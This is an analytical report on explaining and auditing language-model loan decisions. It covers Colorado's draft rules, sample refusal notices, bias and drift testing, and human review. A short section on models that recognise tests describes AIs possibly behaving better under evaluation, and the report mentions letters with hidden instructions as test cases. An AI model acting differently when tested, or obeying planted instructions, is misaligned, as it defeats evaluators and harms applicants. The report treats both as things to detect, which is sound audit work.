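AFSA's position is closer to the draft than the Chamber's is. AFSA asks Colorado to adopt the federal standard of accurate, specific principal reasons, which an unexplainable model would also fail. It objects to the draft's additional detail, arguing that publishing exact scores and cut-offs would help people game or reverse-engineer the models and would give applicants little they could act on. But AFSA also wants lenders to be able to use a standard sentence saying that an automated system produced scores and assessed the application, which on its own would give a refused applicant almost no information.

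AFSA also warns about cost, citing one member company's internal estimate that complying for a single kind of employment decision, made 10 to 15 times a year, would take four to six months of work and more than $200,000. A lender that already sends federal refusal notices would have some of the process in place.

Privacy and consumer groups want stronger rules. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged the department to close "corporate-friendly loopholes" in the statute. Their requests included risk assessments before deployment. EPIC called the proposed rules a positive step, but its counsel Kara Williams testified at the hearing on 26 October that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

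The argument for the two clauses is that without them, a deployer could avoid having to explain its decisions by choosing a system that nobody understands. A lender using a simple scorecard would have to give exact reasons, while a competitor using an opaque model could say it didn't know them. The Chamber is right that the clauses would rule out some systems for some decisions, but federal law already has much the same effect on lending.

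A greater danger is that deployers would comply only in form, by sending out whatever reasons the model writes. The attorney general could tell accurate reasons from false ones only by asking how the deployer had checked them. The duty to keep records gives the attorney general a basis for asking, so the lender should keep its test results with the letter.

Under the August draft, a lender that has to send a federal refusal notice could satisfy Colorado's disclosure duty by adding the instructions for requesting information and the explanation of rights. The draft's two clauses on unexplainable systems would not apply directly to that notice, though Regulation B would still require accurate reasons. The statute itself is stricter, because a federal notice satisfies it only if the notice also meets Colorado's requirements. The lender would be prudent to describe the model's role as well.

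### The October draft and the lawsuit

The department published an interim draft on 6 October. According to Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the draft uses the narrower of two proposed definitions of "materially influence", as the Chamber and AFSA had asked. Under that definition, an output has to be a substantial factor in the decision.

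The interim draft also presumes that an output had this influence if it was about the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision agreed with it. The presumption would apply if a loan officer read an output recommending that an applicant be refused and then refused the applicant. The lender could rebut it by showing, for example, that it consistently applied a fixed cut-off or that the officer independently reviewed substantial information.

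Crenshaw objects that this "conflates correlation with causation", since a careful officer might have refused the applicant anyway. That is true, but only the lender can show what the officer did. If applicants had to prove the model's influence, few could.

Under another provision, an applicant who asked for their personal data would receive the system's final score, recommendation or prediction. The Chamber wants to limit this to the categories of data behind the output, to protect proprietary models. If the model had recommended refusal over a misread bank statement, and the letter gave a different reason, seeing the recommendation would give the applicant evidence that the letter was wrong.

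The statute requires the attorney general to adopt final rules by 1 January 2027. The final rules do not appear to be out yet and may differ from both drafts, so deployers will need to check whether the clauses on unexplainable systems remain. At the October hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for changes, complaining of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The department has kept the January date but indicated that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust, though, as Crenshaw points out, such a statement does not bind it later.

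A lawsuit adds to the uncertainty. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the law that SB 26-189 replaced, and that enforcement is suspended. A challenge to a repealed law might not protect anyone from its replacement. Zweifel-Keegan, writing six weeks after Mills, treats 1 January as the date compliance begins, and a lender would be unwise to plan for a later one.

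### A refusal notice that fails and one that passes

Suppose the lender is in Colorado and has refused the applicant from the earlier test, who has one year of credit history and debt payments of 45% of income. Here is a notice that fails:

> We use advanced AI to assess every application fairly. Unfortunately, you did not meet our internal lending standards on this occasion.

It gives no specific reason, does not explain what the AI did, and offers the applicant no way to learn more or respond.

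The lender could replace the second sentence with the two reasons the model wrote, a high debt-to-income ratio and a short credit history. The notice would then look acceptable but could still be inaccurate. In the test, rewriting the applicant's letter in fluent English cut refusals by 22 percentage points, while reducing the debt ratio alone cut them by 4. If the rewriting changed only the language, and the officer followed the recommendation, then one of the principal reasons for the refusal was the applicant's English, which is missing from the model's reasons.

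The lender needs to decide the application again rather than add "your written English" to the list and send the notice. That addition might be accurate, but it would also document what could be unlawful discrimination by national origin.

Suppose the lender has written criteria for loans of this size: at least two years of credit history, and debt payments of no more than 40% of income. It gives the application form and credit report to a second loan officer, who sees neither the recommendation nor the applicant's letter. This officer applies the criteria and refuses the loan. The lender can then send this notice:

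> We have refused your application for a personal loan of $12,000. The main reasons are that your credit history covers 12 months, when we require at least 24 for this loan, and that your monthly debt payments are 45% of your income, when our limit is 40%. A language model read your application and recommended refusing it, but we set that recommendation aside. A loan officer who had not seen the recommendation made this decision using your application form and credit report. You can use the link below to find out which model and version we used, who developed it, what personal data it used and where the data came from, and to request your data, correct mistakes or ask for a person to review the decision.

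These reasons are specific, they are the ones the second officer applied, and the applicant can act on them. If a credit bureau has missed four years of history under a previous surname, the applicant can see that "12 months" is wrong and send proof. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the October draft by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, makes the same point about jobs. An applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" has nothing to investigate, but one who learns that the employer counted four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve can dispute the count or how the employer applied the requirement.

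Regulation B does not require the lender to publish its limits, and AFSA would probably advise against doing so. The risk of gaming seems small here, since an applicant can't easily invent a year of credit history. The complete notice would also need standard federal wording, such as a statement about discrimination and the name of any credit bureau whose report the lender used. AFSA reports that many lenders are reluctant to alter the federal model form because they might lose the legal protection that comes with it. Lenders could put the Colorado information on a separate page if the final rules allow it.

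The notice is truthful only if the lender applies the same limits to everyone. If the lender approves people with 12 months of credit history when the model recommends approval, and enforces the 24-month minimum only when the model recommends refusal, the model's recommendation is still a reason for the refusal.

### Three ways to use the model

The lender had to decide the application twice to fix this notice. It could avoid the problem by using the model for a different task from the start.

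| Design | Reasons the lender can give | What stays unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| The model recommends approval or refusal | Factors that the lender has tested for this applicant | Factors nobody tested, and why the model weighed any of them as it did |
| The model extracts facts and a scorecard scores them | The exact contribution of each fact | Why the model misread or left out a fact |
| A person decides on written criteria | The criteria that the applicant failed to meet | How the person exercised any discretion, and what a summary left out |

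In the first design, the lender has to establish what drove the model's output for each refusal. The test above took 1,000 queries, so a lender that refuses 500 people a month would need half a million queries a month. It could test fewer factors, but would then be more likely to miss one that mattered. The loan officer might also have refused the loan for reasons other than the factors that drove the output. Thornhill distinguishes what drove an output from why an institution acted on it, and an accurate notice may need to cover both.

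In the second design, the model reads payslips, bank statements and credit reports and fills in the fields of a scorecard. The deployer can then work out the exact reasons for the score by simple arithmetic, as shown earlier. These reasons explain the score correctly even if the facts entered in the scorecard are wrong.

Suppose an applicant uses 30% of their credit, has missed two payments and has been in the same job for five years. The three-input scorecard from earlier gives log-odds of default of −3.0 + 1.2 + 1.0 − 1.2 = −2.0, or a 12% risk. This is below the lender's 20% limit, so the lender approves the loan. If the model misreads "5 years" as five months, the last term shrinks to −0.1, the log-odds rise to −0.9 and the risk becomes 29%. The lender then refuses the loan, and its letter gives short employment as the first reason, which describes the calculation exactly even though the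 input was false.

If the model extracts 12 facts from each application and gets each one right 99% of the time, it will make at least one error in about 11% of applications, assuming that the errors are independent. Not all of these errors would change the decision. The lender can catch some by having the model quote the passage behind each fact, so that software or an employee can check the fact against it. Applicants can catch others if the refusal letter states the facts. An applicant might be puzzled by "short employment" but would see the mistake in "5 months in your current job".

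The design works only if the model is limited to facts that someone can check. If a field requires the model to judge whether the applicant's employment is "stable", the answer may depend on the applicant's name or English. The scorecard would then show exactly how much "unstable employment" counted, but not why the model applied that label. Even a factual field can require judgement, such as whether irregular freelance work counts as a job. The lender needs written definitions for such cases and should send unclear ones to a person.

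The scorecard would count as an automated system under Colorado's statute, so the lender would still owe applicants notices and disclosures. The Chamber has asked the department to exclude tools that apply fixed human criteria, but a scorecard that predicts default with weights learned from past loans probably wouldn't qualify for that exclusion. In the EU, Article 15(1)(h) would clearly apply if the scorecard refused people without an officer's involvement, though the lender could explain the scorecard's result much more easily than a language model's recommendation.

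In the third design, an officer applies written criteria and the model at most organises or summarises the documents. Colorado's statute excludes tools used solely for these purposes, so the lender might owe no disclosure under it. Regulation B would still require reasons, and these must relate to what the officer actually reviewed. The exclusion makes sense only if the summary is neutral. A summary that omits a pay rise or describes an applicant as "struggling" can affect the decision as much as a recommendation, and both the officer and the applicant may fail to notice.

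A human decision-maker does not remove the risk of unfairness either. AFSA argues that a lender can test an automated model for discrimination and apply it consistently, whereas unstructured human discretion is a well-documented source of unequal treatment. Precise criteria reduce that discretion, but if they cover every case, a simple program could apply them instead of the officer.

For a lender that must explain every refusal, the second design looks best for ordinary applications. It uses the language model to read documents, where someone can check the results, and weighs risk with a formula that the lender can explain. It loses whatever the model might have learned from the applicant's letter or from unusual combinations of facts. The lender can measure that loss by comparing the designs on past loans. Unless the loss is large, the lender would find it hard to justify a design that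 gives applicants less reliable reasons.

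## What can testing from outside show?

A lender can send a model the lender's own loan applications and check the replies to measure how often the model makes mistakes and whether changing an applicant's name changes the recommendation. This testing requires a few thousand queries and staff time, but no access to the weights. The results cannot rule out rare failures, and they reveal little about inputs that nobody thought to include.

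### A test on the lender's own cases

The lender first has to decide what counts as a failure. Errors that staff can check are a more useful measure than repayment or agreement with past decisions. By this measure, the model fails if it recommends refusing someone who meets the lender's written criteria, recommends approving someone who doesn't, or misstates a fact in the application. The lender can measure repayment only for loans it made, and a model could score well on agreement with past decisions by copying the loan officers' mistakes.

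Two employees should judge each test case separately, before either sees the model's answer. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, point out that even trained people using the same rulebook label the same texts differently. They cite an audit of ten widely used machine-learning test sets, in which an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. An answer key with that many errors can't be used to measure a failure rate of 0.3%, so a third person should recheck every case where the model and the key differ. This recheck will still miss cases where the model and the key make the same mistake.

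The cases should be a random sample of recent applications, including those with missing pages and poor scans. The lender should leave out any application that staff used while writing the system prompt, because they probably adjusted the prompt until the model got that one right. The lender can draw extra cases for rare kinds of applicant and report them separately.

The test has to match the live system in everything that could affect the answer, such as the model version, the system prompt, the reasoning effort and the order of the documents. The lender then runs each application several times. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend running a fixed, scripted prompt repeatedly on one version and reporting both the centre and the spread of the results. They also warn that a stable measure can be consistently wrong. For example, a model could recommend refusing the same qualified applicant in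 every run.

The lender should report each failure rate with its margin of uncertainty. It should also repeat the test after any change that could make the old results irrelevant, such as a new model version, an edited prompt, a redesigned application form or a new group of customers.

### No failures in 1,000 applications

Suppose the lender tests 1,000 independent applications and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.3% and smaller when p is higher. The lender can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.3%. When a test finds no failures, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately this upper limit.

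| Cases tested, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 50,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | about 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | about 150 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | about 15 |

The true number may be much lower than 150, which is only an upper bound. But a lender that reports "no failures in testing" without the bound gives its managers a false sense of safety.

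The bound also assumes that the cases are independent and that staff catch every failure. If the lender runs 100 applications ten times each, it has 1,000 answers but only 100 independent cases, and the bound is 3%. If it tests 1,000 independent cases but staff overlook one failure in five, the bound rises to about 0.37%, or nearly 190 failures in 50,000 decisions.

An overall bound can hide a much higher failure rate in a small group. Suppose 2% of applicants are recent immigrants with foreign credit records. A random sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them, and 20 cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. To lower the bound for this group to 0.3%, the lender would have to test 1,000 such applicants without a failure.

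### Single tries and repeated tries

A model that gets an application right once may get it wrong the next time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers had 18 models answer every question six times.

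The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. On this measure the same five models averaged 86%, with scores from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Some fall is inevitable, because a model that got 97% of tries right, with its errors scattered at random, would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The models did better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six tries, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

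The single-try figure better indicates how many mistakes the lender should expect, because the lender will normally process each application once. The repeated tries help show whether two applicants with the same finances would get the same recommendation. They also help show how far to trust a passed test, since a model that gets a case wrong half the time has an even chance of passing a test that runs the case once.

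The percentages themselves don't carry over to loan applications. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, so the exam is harder for models than a random set of easy questions would be. Visual perception errors made up 73% of wrong answers. On text-only groups, the nine best models got all 16 answers right 83% to 97% of the time, compared with 64% to 89% on groups with images. A lender that sends scanned payslips as images should test those separately, because reading text in images was among the models' weakest skills, though it was among the easiest tasks for people.

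Kelly and colleagues also raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score from 63% to 80.5% by changing its reasoning effort from low to high. A lender that tests the model at the high setting but runs it at the low one to save money has tested a different system from the one it uses. The human volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, so it makes sense to give loan officers the same test cases as the model and compare failure rates.

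### Changing only the name

To look for bias, the lender can send each application twice in separate conversations, changing only the applicant's name. This extends to thousands of applications the kind of check that it might make on a single disputed refusal. Suppose it does this with 2,000 applications, using names typical of group A and group B, and gets these invented results:

| | Group B name: approve | Group B name: refuse |
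|---|---|---|
| **Group A name: approve** | 1,310 | 60 |
| **Group A name: refuse** | 30 | 600 |

The name made no difference in 1,910 pairs. In 60 pairs the model recommended refusing only the group B version, and in 30 it recommended refusing only the group A version. The refusal rates were 33% for group B names and 31.5% for group A names, a net gap of 1.5 percentage points.

McNemar's test measures whether such a gap could easily be chance. It ignores the pairs that agree, because they contain no information about which name did better. If names had no systematic effect, each of the 90 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With b flips against one group and c against the other, the statistic is

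(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 30)² / 90 = 10

Chance alone would produce a value of 10 or more about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002). Some researchers subtract 1 from the difference before squaring it, which makes the test slightly more cautious and lowers the statistic to 9.3, but the conclusion is the same. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.6 to 2.4 points, so the lender has good evidence of a bias against group B names but only a rough idea of its size.

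The recommendation changed in 4.5% of pairs, more often than the net gap suggests. If there had been 45 flips each way, the net gap would have been zero, even though the model would still have given 90 applicants a different answer under a different name. Some of the flips may be random. The lender can check by also sending each application twice under the same name and counting how often the recommendation changes.

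A small test can easily miss a bias of this size. With 200 applications and the same rates, there would be six flips one way and three the other. The statistic would be 1, and chance alone produces a value at least that large about a third of the time. If a lender reported "no significant bias" from this result, the reason would be that its test was too small.

Even a large test shows only the effect of what the lender changed. Swapping names cannot show whether a rule that applies equally to everyone, such as a minimum credit history, excludes far more people from one group. It also cannot show which of the two recommendations was correct, or whether the loan officer would have followed it.

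### Recent paired tests

Published tests of this kind have produced conflicting results, partly because they used different models and changed different things. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of fictitious candidates for real American job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

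The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, returned a yes for only the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and for only the Black-sounding name in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. An earlier field experiment with large American employers found a gap of 1.6 points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3 points, although two of those results were no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

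This is thin evidence of a general reversal because it includes only one model from 2023, but it is a good reason to retest after an upgrade. GPT-4o-mini slightly favoured Black-sounding names and GPT-5.4-mini had no detectable gap, so an employer that moved from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o-mini and then to GPT-5.4-mini would have had a different result each time.

In lending, *Hidden in the Reasons* changed the neighbourhood instead of the name. The researchers submitted 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents, both unchanged and with neighbourhood figures from a mostly White area of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four models refused the unchanged applications significantly more often. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York state, but 34% of the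 same applications with neighbourhood figures from White areas.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had almost no gap in its decisions but a large one in its reasons. Among the New York applications that it refused in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason for 51% of the Hispanic-area versions and 8% of the White-area ones. A lender that counted only refusals would have missed this. An applicant can't act on "other", and it may be too vague to satisfy American credit law.

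Instructions not to discriminate were unreliable. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12 points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. All four models were small, however, and the prompts contained no credit scores or savings, so the neighbourhood may have influenced their answers more than it would in a complete application.

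Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less bias in larger models when names were the only signal. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each request, the model had to rate one applicant, make a yes-or-no decision, or rank four applicants. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. Being first on the list helped a candidate about as much as any demographic difference did.

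Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether their method could detect bias by planting artificial disparities of known size in the triage rankings. The analysis reliably recovered the larger ones but not the smallest, so a small real bias could have gone unnoticed. They also had only 12 basic profiles for each field. A lender could run the same kind of test by switching a few dozen group B approvals to refusals in its own results and checking that its analysis detects the change.

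The two lending studies don't contradict each other, because the model, the signal or the missing financial details could explain the difference in their results. For the same reason, a lender can't rely on either study to predict how its own model will treat its applicants.

### Is the API still serving the same model?

A test result is useful only while the model stays the same. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 by asking each whether 1,000 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Half the numbers were prime, and the June version answered "no" for almost all 1,000. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the average reply shrank from 638 characters to four. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task, from 50% to 76%. OpenAI offered the two versions under different dates, so it did not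 secretly change a fixed version, but a customer who switched to the newer one could have lost accuracy without expecting to.

A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* lists several possible changes, including further training, storing the weights less precisely to save money, and editing the system prompt. Comparing one old reply with one new one won't reveal such a change, because an unchanged model often answers the same prompt in different words.

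Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of replies instead. The tester sends 20 to 25 prompts about ten times each to a trusted copy of the model, and does the same with the API. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt depends on how many positions contain the same character. The test statistic is

average similarity within the first collection + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the two

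Suppose replies from the same collection match at 60% of positions, and replies from different collections at 52%. The statistic is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.52 = 0.16. It would be close to zero if both collections came from the same model. To check whether 0.16 is unusually large, the tester randomly shuffles the replies between the two collections, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 0.16 or more, the tester concludes that the API is serving something different.

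In simulations with altered models, the test had a median detection rate of 77%. When the researchers applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

The lender has no trusted copy of a closed-weight model, but it can save replies when it finishes its loan tests and compare later replies with those. This can show that the model has changed since the tests, but not that the developer was serving the advertised model in the first place.

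Checks are far cheaper if the API returns token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* proposes sending the letter "x" repeatedly and averaging the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. In tests on open-weight models, this method could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly checks would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for *Model Equality Testing*. The method found no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints in the study. But of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, only 23% returned the probabilities the method needs.

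If a lender buys access through a reseller, the reseller might also pass its requests to a cheaper model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports that one reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" gave statistically different answers from the official versions. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a quick test for this in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* The tester asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because different models tend to pick different items. In trials with four advertised models, asking five such questions 50 times each gave the right result more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents.

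The lender would need the official API for comparison. A reseller serving the right model can also fail this test if it changes a setting. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest reseller could recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If the lender runs a daily test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 18 a year even if nothing changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with statistics designed for continuous monitoring, which accumulate evidence across checks and let the tester stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

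New hardware or software at the developer can also set off an alarm, so the lender should rerun its loan tests to check whether recommendations have changed. It would also be sensible to include some borderline applications among the monitoring prompts, because a slight change in the model is most likely to flip the recommendations on those. The checks are cheap enough to run even when a contract fixes the version.

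### Rare failures and unforeseen inputs

Random sampling is an inefficient way to look for rare failures. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in no more than one in 10,000 applications, the lender would need about 30,000 cases without one, and staff would have to check them all. The lender can find more failures for the same effort by writing difficult cases, such as payslips that contradict each other or a letter containing hidden instructions to the model. A single failure on these cases proves that a problem exists, but they can't provide a failure rate because they are not typical applications.

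Testers won't think of everything, and experience with one difficult case may not help with the next. In one group of spatial questions in the Google exam, reviewers confirmed that all four versions had the same logic and a clear answer. Yet 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. It drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three versions together drew only 11. Someone who had tested only those three would have had little warning that models would fail the fourth.

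Past applications also can't include new kinds of forgery or payslip. The lender can reduce this risk by running the model on live applications for a few weeks before any loan officer sees its recommendations. After launch, staff can check a random sample every month. At 100 applications a month, ten months without a failure would give the same 0.3% bound as the original test, provided that neither the model nor the mix of applicants had changed much. This is slow, but it tests the model on the inputs that applicants send.

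### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test might behave better in it than in ordinary use. Bias tests are particularly easy to spot if they show the model several applicants who are identical except for their names.

Vohra and Ravikiran measured how easily models recognize a fairness test. After a model had ranked four candidates who differed only in demographics, they showed it the request in a new session and asked what the request was for. The models always picked a fairness test from a list of possible answers, and they identified one in their own words 89% of the time. When the candidates also differed in quality, only 2% of the answers in the models' own words mentioned a fairness or bias test. The models still picked it from the list 70% of the time, but they also picked it 74% of the time for control requests with no demographic contrast, so the list itself apparently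 prompted the answer.

These figures do not show that recognition changed the rankings. The models ranked candidates with identical qualifications as equal every time, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a detail such as a hobby. The models may have done this to appear fair, or simply because the qualifications were identical. A model's later comments about a request are also weak evidence of what affected its answer.

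The lender's paired test is harder for the model to recognise as a test, because each request contains only one application. If the lender uses real applications in their usual format and mixes the test requests with its normal traffic, the model has very little evidence that it is being tested. Deliberately difficult cases are harder to disguise, since a letter with hidden instructions may look contrived however the lender sends it.

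If the model recognised a test, the lender would probably not find out directly, because the evidence might be in the raw reasoning or the activations, which only the developer can examine. But the lender can compare the failure rate in its tests with the rate in its monthly samples of live decisions, which staff choose only after the model has answered. If the live rate is clearly higher, either the applications have changed or the model performs better on tests than on live applications.

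## Can human review make up for what cannot be inspected?

Human review can make up for some of what cannot be inspected. A loan officer can catch a misread payslip by checking the original, without knowing how the model works. But an officer who sees one application at a time can't tell that the model marks applicants down for imperfect English. In experiments, reviewers also miss many errors they could have found and overturn correct advice. Review can therefore leave a lender with about as many wrong decisions as before, or more.

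### What the law expects of a reviewer

The AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between provider and deployer. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26(2), in the same copy, requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Like the other high-risk duties, both duties apply to credit scoring from 2 December 2027.

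*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act, by focusing on providers, does too little to address how design and context cause automation bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but a lender using the system decides how many applications a loan officer has to clear in a day.

Colorado's statute is more detailed. For the "meaningful human review" that refused applicants can request, the Colorado General Assembly requires a reviewer who:

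- has authority to approve, change or override the decision
- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available
- has training in conducting the review
- does not default to the system's output
- has enough information to understand the output's intended use, its limitations, the categories of input and the principal factors behind it

The deployer can meet the last condition without disclosing source code or model weights if it uses a scorecard. But not even the developer of a frontier language model can reliably name the principal factors in its decisions, so the condition runs into the same opacity that human review was supposed to make up for. The reasons the model writes are no substitute, and the lender has the resources to test them only for disputed refusals.

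The EU text is less strict on this point. It says overseers should be able to interpret the output "taking into account" the tools and methods available, so it may require little where no good tools exist.

### How often do reviewers catch errors?

Adding a person to a good model often makes the results worse. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu et al., 2020) lists earlier studies in which people made decisions with the help of an AI that provided explanations. In one, people predicted loan defaults better with the AI than without it, but the AI alone did better still. The same was true of the other studies with full figures. Bansal and colleagues then chose problems on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. People with AI advice did better on these than either people or the AI alone, probably because people and the AI could each correct some of the other's mistakes.

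Ben Green drew a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that people cannot reliably prevent an algorithm's harms, so requiring oversight gives a false sense of security and lets agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the results.

Later experiments give Green considerable support. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people with experience of used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers picked the cases so that its advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice, but also 28% of the right advice. Right advice was three times as common, so their overrides added more than twice as many errors as they fixed. Participants were right 62% to 67% of the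 time, depending on what the screen showed, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the model. They were not professionals and received a fixed payment, so loan officers may well do better.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong, and on those 12 the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

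Training does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half of them got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and this group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped.

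A lender would not keep a model that was wrong as often as the advice in these experiments. Results can look much better with a more accurate model. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer.

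### Do explanations help?

Explanations mostly make people agree with the model more. Bansal and colleagues tested several kinds on 1,626 people, who judged the sentiment of reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and people were no more accurate than when they saw only the AI's confidence.

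Mishra and colleagues found much the same with a current language model. When the model explained itself, people followed right advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%) but were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Total accuracy rose slightly because the model was usually right, so agreeing with it more often produced more right answers. The researchers also tried showing people the model's separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, but people then rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8%, down from 41.9%).

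Citations can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, looked at a language model's answer with its sources, and then gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 errors but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. When the model was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the study did not assign supportive citations at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder.

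The most encouraging result comes from debt cases. American courts often rule for a creditor by default because the debtor never responds, and staff are supposed to check the paperwork first. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of review with 66 law students, half of whom used a system that recommended a finding on each legal requirement and quoted the relevant lines from the case file. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and about 26% faster. They caught most of the system's mistakes, and on six of the seven requirements they scored slightly higher than the system alone.

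Both systems cited sources, but one set of citations helped people catch mistakes while the other seemed to mislead them. One plausible reason is that people can check whether the date of last payment was 4 December 2022 by reading a quoted line from a file, whereas a physician who reads a passage from a medical textbook must still decide whether it fits the patient. If that is right, the lender should show its officers the line of the bank statement that supports each fact, and leave out the model's paragraph about why the applicant is a poor risk.

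### Ten thousand recommendations

Suppose the lender's model makes 10,000 recommendations and 5% of them are wrong. Officers review them all, catch 40% of the wrong ones and overturn 2% of the right ones. They fix 200 of the 500 errors, which leaves 300, but they also overturn 190 of the 9,500 right recommendations. The lender ends up with 490 wrong decisions, compared with 500 if it had followed the model every time. At four minutes per application, the review takes 667 hours and reduces the number of wrong decisions by ten.

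In general, if w is the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that officers catch, and o the share of right ones that they overturn, review reduces errors only when

w × c > (1 − w) × o

Here the left side is 0.020 and the right side is 0.019. If officers overturned 2.2% of correct recommendations instead of 2%, review would do more harm than good. The table changes one number at a time.

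| Change to the example | Wrong decisions without review | Wrong decisions with review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 490 |
| Officers catch 80% of wrong recommendations | 500 | 290 |
| Officers overturn 1% of right recommendations | 500 | 395 |
| The model is wrong 20% of the time | 2,000 | 1,360 |
| The model is wrong 1% of the time | 100 | 258 |

The last row shows a problem for a lender that upgrades to a better model but keeps the same review, because reviewers then have fewer errors to catch and more right answers that they could wrongly change.

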